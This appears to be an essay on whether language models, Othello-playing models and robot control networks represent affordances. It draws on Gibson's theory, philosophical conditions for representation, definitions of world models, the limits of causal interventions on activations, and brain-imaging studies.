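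The designers trained this output on labelled regions, so its accuracy is not evidence that learning to control a robot produces affordance representations by itself. *AffordanceVLA* (Yu, You and colleagues, 2026) adds separate predictions of which object to use, where to touch it and its three-dimensional shape, and explains that a direct mapping from images and language to physical movements is hard to learn. This difficulty is a reason to build affordances in, but it doesn't show that models without such outputs lack affordance representations.

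The marked regions are also narrower than affordances in the usual sense because they depend on the instruction. If the robot has to move a fork, the output needn't mark a mug that the robot could also pick up. The network that marks the regions receives no measurements of the arm or gripper beyond what the camera shows, and its training labels indicate where to act for the task, not whether this particular robot can act there. It could therefore mark the handle of a mug that is out of reach.

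## How far does the comparison with affordances in animals go?

A mug out of a robot's reach doesn't afford grasping to that robot, even if a network marks it as graspable in an image. This fits Gibson's original idea of an affordance. But he used the idea to explain how animals can act without the kind of internal representation that researchers look for in language models, which limits the comparison.

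### Gibson's theory

According to the entry on affordances in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Gibson thought of affordances as features of the environment, not as mental states. An apple affords eating to most people but not to cats, and it still affords eating to a person who isn't hungry. An affordance therefore depends on an animal's body and abilities but not on its current needs. In the first experiment specifically on affordances, published in 1984, Warren asked people whether they could climb stairs of various heights. Their answers were correct and varied with the length of their legs. Later studies found that people adapt quickly when their abilities change, and that even young children can judge what someone else can do.

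Psychologists disagree about whether an affordance is a property of an object, like the fragility of glass, or a relation between an object and an animal. Either way, you need to know something about the agent to know whether the affordance exists. Raja and de Wit (2024), in *Affordance switching in self-organizing brain-body-environment systems*, add that social norms can matter too. For example, whether you can cross a street depends on norms as well as on the street and your body. By that standard, a legal move in Othello can be an affordance even though the rules forbid the other moves without making them physically impossible.

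Gibson's more controversial claim is that animals perceive affordances directly. On his theory, an ant can perceive that it can eat a drop of honey without first identifying the honey, remembering that honey contains sugar, and inferring that it is edible. This is possible because the light and chemicals around an animal already contain enough information to specify what it can do. For example, the whole scene flows outwards when you walk forwards and inwards when you walk backwards, so you can tell your direction from the flow without any model of the room. Animals also produce such information by acting, for instance by turning their heads or moving closer. In a passage that Raja and de Wit quote, Gibson called this hypothesis radical, because it means that animals perceive what things mean for them instead of adding the meaning in their minds.

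Suppose a probe can decode from a model's activations that a key is within reach. In Gibson's sense, the affordance is a relation between the agent and the key, so the activations can at most represent it. Gibson thought animals could act without such representations, so a model that needs one to choose an action differs from animals as he described them. This doesn't refute his theory, which is about animals that move around, not programs that receive text.

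Gibson's theory also makes a high floor less of a problem. If a simple feature of the input reliably specifies what an animal can do, the animal perceives the affordance by detecting that feature, so explanations based on the input and on affordances are compatible. The features differ in reliability, however. Optical flow indicates direction because of the geometry of light, while the rule "the key is in the box named last" depends on how English speakers usually order their sentences. An animal can also turn its head to see more, but a model reading a description can't find out what the writer left out, though an agent that can run commands can do something similar to looking around.

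### Looser senses of the word

Many researchers use the word "affordance" without adopting Gibson's theory of perception. In an influential 1988 book, the designer Donald Norman treated affordances as a kind of mental representation. In robotics, *Action Generation Adapted to Low-Level and High-Level Robot-Object Interaction States* describes several systems that define an affordance as a learned relation between an action, an object and an effect. In this sense, a robot learns an affordance when it learns that pushing a ball makes it roll.

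Neuroscientists often say that a brain region represents affordances if its activity varies with the available actions. In *Representation of navigational affordances and ego-motion in the occipital place area*, Kamps, Chen and colleagues (2025) used films to test whether three regions represent, for example, whether you can walk to the left, to the right or both. *Action information is integrated into entorhinal representations of conceptual space* reports that activity in the right entorhinal cortex, which is next to the hippocampus, was more similar for two states of an abstract space if they had more available actions in common. The left entorhinal cortex showed no such effect. Vafa and colleagues similarly tested whether Othello models group boards by their legal moves.

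Studies of language models use "affordance" in this looser sense, and some of them study something narrower. Some psychologists distinguish affordances from invitations, the few possible actions that an agent notices because they are relevant at the moment. For example, a chair affords crawling under, but you rarely notice this. The regions that Afford-VLA marks for a robot's current task and the next object to handle in RePlace are closer to invitations. A model could represent these well but represent few of the other actions available to it.

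### Whose affordances?

In a thought experiment by Bender and Koller, two people on separate islands communicate by telegraph over an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually takes over one side of the conversation. It can send plausible messages about coconuts, but it has no way of connecting the word to coconuts. If its internal states track any affordances of coconuts, these are affordances for the islanders rather than for the octopus.

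Young children also track other people's affordances. For a language model, the agent may be a person in the text, a character or robot that the model controls, or the model itself. A good test therefore has to specify the agent and change something relevant to that agent.

| Agent | Possible action | Change that should make it impossible |
|---|---|---|
| A person in the text | Mike can cover his face with a newspaper | Someone has soaked the newspaper |
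| A character that the model controls | The character can go left in a maze | Someone puts a wall there |
| The model itself | It can play a song by calling a tool | A developer removes the tool |

What an environment affords a person also depends on their body, as *Body size as a metric for the affordable world* found when people imagined being much smaller or larger. A language model can write a command for a tool at any time, but whether anything happens depends on the software that receives it. The model's affordances therefore depend on that software. They also depend on the model's own abilities if the question is whether it needs a calculator.

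Most of the text that models learn from describes people. If a model without access to a telephone offered to call a restaurant, it would be treating a person's affordances as its own. Researchers could test for this by describing one situation and asking what a person could do in it and what the model could do. But the prompt usually lists the available tools, so a probe could read the answer from the list. A better test would include a tool that is on the list but has failed every time the model has called it.

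### What makes an internal state a representation?

Even in the looser sense, a model has to represent an affordance and not merely contain some activations that go along with it. One of Millière and Buckner's conditions for this was that the state could misrepresent the feature. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes four conditions that are jointly enough:

- **Information:** The state carries information about the feature.
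- **Exploitability:** The system is able to use that information.
- **Behaviour:** Using it enables behaviour related to the feature that survives small changes in the circumstances.
- **Role:** The state is part of the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

A map of Toronto carries information about the streets and also about the ink at the factory that printed it. If you use the map to find your way, it represents the streets to you but not the ink. Yetman leaves out misrepresentation because the accuracy of a representation doesn't determine whether the behaviour succeeds. A driver who uses only highways will navigate just as well with a map that has all the other streets wrong.

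Behaviour alone can't show that a system has a representation. Yetman imagines Maha, who has to pick up her children by a route she has never driven. She might get there using a map, but she could also get there by trying every route, or by a habit of turning right that happens to work in that neighbourhood.

From the probes and edits, Yetman concludes that Othello-GPT meets all four conditions for representing the board. The condition on behaviour is the least definite, because robustness depends on which circumstances you count. The model trained on championship games did well in ordinary play but not after researchers replaced some of its moves. That may count as robust if you want to explain its predictions of championship games, but not if you want to explain its play in general. Yetman is also neutral about whether models represent the world or only features of text, so these conditions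 can't settle the dispute about the key. If a model uses "the box named last" to answer questions, it could still count as having a representation, but of the wording.

### Does the training history matter?

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, asks what would settle what a model represents. He considers representations that work like maps, where relations between internal states mirror relations between things in the world. Such matches are easy to find, since distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might by chance match distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Williams therefore requires that the internal relations affect the system's processing and that their match with the world helps explain the system's success.

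An experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick bears on the first requirement. They extracted a vector that a model added when it changed "Poland" into "Warsaw". Adding the same vector in other contexts pushed the model from "China" towards "Beijing" and from "Somalia" towards "Mogadishu", though it had no effect in 37% of cases. The model's later processing evidently responds to at least some relations between vectors.

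What counts as success is harder to settle. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but most people haven't heard and still write "Warsaw". A model that answers "Warsaw" is wrong, but its answer matches what people write. Following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, Williams judges success by what reinforced the behaviour in the past. Pretraining rewards probable text, so by that standard "Warsaw" is still a success. Training on people's ratings of a model's answers for honesty and helpfulness can reward truth, in which case "Warsaw" is a failure.

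A pretrained model could still represent the world, because it might compute where a country's capital is as a step towards predicting what someone would write. To test this, Williams proposes changing the activations to match either the real relation between countries and capitals or the associations between their names, and seeing which change helps more. The two should differ for pairs such as Australia and Sydney, which may occur together more often than Australia and its capital, Canberra. Researchers have edited the locations that models represent for cities, but they haven't compared the effect with that of editing word associations.

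Othello-GPT learned only to predict game transcripts. On Williams's account, its old predictions would still count as successes if the rules of Othello changed. But its response to edited boards that no legal game can reach suggests that it relies on a match with the board, not just with familiar sequences.

On this account, the training signal matters for affordances. OpenVLA learned only from demonstrations, so for it success means matching the demonstrator. When an agent is trained with rewards for completing tasks, actions that don't work count as failures. However, two models with identical parameters would behave identically even if only one had been trained on ratings. Their different histories may determine what their states are about, but can't help anyone predict which model will fail.

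### A test against trivial cases

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give a definition that doesn't mention history. A network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear probe, can turn its activations into a simplified description of the world. For a robot vacuum cleaner, that could be its position on a floor plan. They then add conditions to exclude uninteresting cases:

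- The world model is **learned** if no equally simple function could produce the same description from the input.
- It is **emergent** if no equally simple function could produce it from the output.
- It is **causal** if it predicts some aspect of the output, which researchers can test by changing it.

The condition on the input resembles the floor described earlier. An average of static word vectors is a weighted sum over the words of the input, so whatever a linear probe can predict about a city from that average doesn't count as learned. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg say that Gurnee and Tegmark's maps would need more work to meet the condition. When the activations contain far more numbers than the input, a probe has more values to use, so they suggest comparing the network with a random one.

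The table applies the first two conditions to four facts about an Othello game.

| Fact | Learned? | Emergent? |
|---|---|---|
| D3 is empty | No, because D3 is empty until its token appears | Yes |
| The disc on D4 belongs to the player about to move | Yes, as far as tests have shown | Yes |
| The player about to move can play D3 | Yes | No, because the model's output shows it |
| The opponent could play D3 if it were their turn | Yes | Probably |

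The most important affordance, the legal move, is not emergent. This means that a successful probe for it adds little, as with the best action in RePlace, though the model may still represent it.

The opponent's moves would make a better test, because they are affordances on the same board but don't appear in the model's output. Objects that an agent could reach but should leave alone would also make a better test, for the same reason. A successful probe for either would be more informative than another probe for the next action, though researchers would still have to show that the model uses the information the probe finds.

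Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a world model causally complete if it alone determines the output. The Othello model trained on random games comes close, since it accepted almost the same continuations after different openings that led to the same board. They expect researchers to find, at most, world models that work for some kinds of input in a general-purpose model. Their definition covers only the current state, and they leave the effects of actions to future work. A model could therefore meet the definition by representing that a key is within reach, without representing what would happen if you grabbed it.

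### What interventions can't show

All these accounts rely on interventions to show that a model uses a representation, but an intervention can produce activations that never occur in normal processing. Suppose a model's natural activations are pairs of numbers that fill a circle of radius 1. If you take the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), you get (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that three common kinds of intervention move activations away from their natural range.

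This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference. To show when it isn't, they constructed a tiny network with three units:

unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers A if the units add up to more than zero, and B otherwise. Each answer has two natural activation vectors. The intervention takes the average difference between the A vectors and the B vectors, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adds it to each B vector.

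| Activations | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B vector, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B vector, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both edits change the answer to A, as intended. But the first works only through unit 3, which is never active on natural inputs, so it gives no evidence of how the network normally arrives at A.

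One remedy is to move the edited activations to the nearest point between natural ones. Here that point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two natural A vectors, yet the network's answer goes back to B. This point isn't a natural activation either, so the network's answer there doesn't show how it normally works. Grant and colleagues, however, take the return to B as confirmation that the original effect came from leaving the natural range.

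They also trained interventions to produce activations close to the average of natural ones with the intended properties. In a language model, this brought the edited activations closer to natural ones without making the intervention less accurate. They caution that an edit may still involve a hidden pathway even when this distance is smaller. They recommend reporting the distance and repeating edits in different contexts, because an edit that seems harmless in one context can change the answer in another.

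*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, automates part of this check. It flags edited activations that lie far from the natural distribution, then classes them as harmless if the edit had less than a tenth of the original effect and as pernicious otherwise. These labels are useful as warnings, but a successful edit should have a large effect, so a large effect alone can't show that something went wrong. An edit with a small effect in one context can also make a change that would appear in another.

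The kind of effect matters too, because a network with only two possible answers can easily give the intended one for the wrong reason. In Othello, the edits changed a whole set of predicted moves, and the new sets were almost exactly right even on boards that legal play can't produce. An unrelated pathway seems unlikely to produce that by accident.

An edit to a model's activations can also change several facts at once. Yetman describes a control, proposed by the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, in which researchers edit one property and check that probes for other properties still give the same predictions. If an edit moves the key, for example, probes should still find you and the coin in the same places. But the prediction of the "within reach" probe should change, because that fact depends on where the key is. Researchers therefore have to decide in advance which facts an edit should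 leave unchanged.

An edit that has no effect is also ambiguous, because a model may store the same information in two places. Yetman compares this to a house that is struck by lightning during a grease fire and burns down, where preventing only one of the two wouldn't have saved it. Researchers can rerun a model on the same input and remove each copy separately, then both together, but only if they know where the copies are.

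A more general problem is that the mapping between activations and the facts they are supposed to represent may be too powerful. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under assumptions it describes as reasonable, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. Suppose a model's activations contain only a copy of the story about the key. A powerful enough mapping could work out the key's location from the copy, change it, and then produce the activations for a different story in which the key is in the other box. The model's answer would change as intended, even though only the mapping had tracked the key.

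Researchers usually avoid this by allowing only linear mappings, as Nanda and colleagues did for Othello. This assumes that models store the relevant facts linearly. Without that assumption, the paper finds no principled way to trade off how simple a mapping is against how well it fits. The definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg also depends on which functions researchers choose to count as simple. Choosing these functions before the experiment and applying the same procedure to an untrained network would at least show how much the mapping can do on its own.

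### Brains, people and vision networks

Researchers face similar questions when they look for affordances in human brains. *Representation of locomotive action affordances in human behavior, brains, and deep neural networks* (Bartnik et al., 2025) compared people with artificial neural networks that process images. The researchers showed people photographs of indoor and outdoor places and asked which of six ways of moving each place allowed: walking, cycling, driving, swimming, boating or climbing. They also recorded brain activity with MRI.

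For each pair of photographs, they could compare how similar the brain's responses were with how similar the possible actions were. In parts of the visual cortex that respond to scenes, the two matched to some extent. The objects, materials or type of place in the photographs didn't explain the match, and it didn't depend on the task people did in the scanner. An earlier conference presentation, *Unveiling task-dependent action affordance representations* (Bartnik, Vukšić and colleagues, 2024), had called the representations task-dependent. Whether they depend on the task matters for the comparison with Gibson, because a lake affords swimming whether or not you are looking for somewhere to swim.

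Networks trained to recognise objects or scenes matched people's judgments and brain activity less well for affordances than for objects. Training networks directly on the possible actions, or using representations of language about those actions, brought them closer to people's judgments. Iris Groen, the neuroscientist who led the team, says in the University of Amsterdam's *What the human brain can do that AI can't* (2025) that even the best AI models didn't give exactly the same answers as people. The comparison included GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced. Groen attributes the difference to people's experience of acting in a physical world.

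The study didn't test that explanation, because it didn't compare otherwise similar networks with and without experience of acting. People and networks differ in many ways besides having a body. The improvement from language also suggests that some of the missing information is available in text. Nor does a poor match with the brain show that a network lacks information about affordances, since a network can correctly judge that you can swim in a lake even if its activations are organised quite differently from human brain activity.

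The brain results are also limited. They show that brain activity carries information about possible actions, but the researchers didn't change that activity to see whether people's choices changed. Simple visual features may also account for some of these findings. *Early spatiotemporal dynamics of navigational affordance coding in the dorsal visual cortex* reports that information about where people can walk appears early and tends to be strongest in early visual cortex, which mainly processes features such as edges. Decoding an affordance from a brain region therefore doesn't show that the region worked it out, because the decoder may be relying on these simpler features.

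The study offers a method for testing language models but little direct evidence about them, because the activations it compared with the brain came from networks that process images. Researchers could give a language model written descriptions of the same places and test whether its activations group them by possible actions, after accounting for the objects, materials and words mentioned. A frozen lake and a lake in summer would make a good pair, because their descriptions could share nearly all their words even though you can walk across only the frozen lake and swim only in the other.
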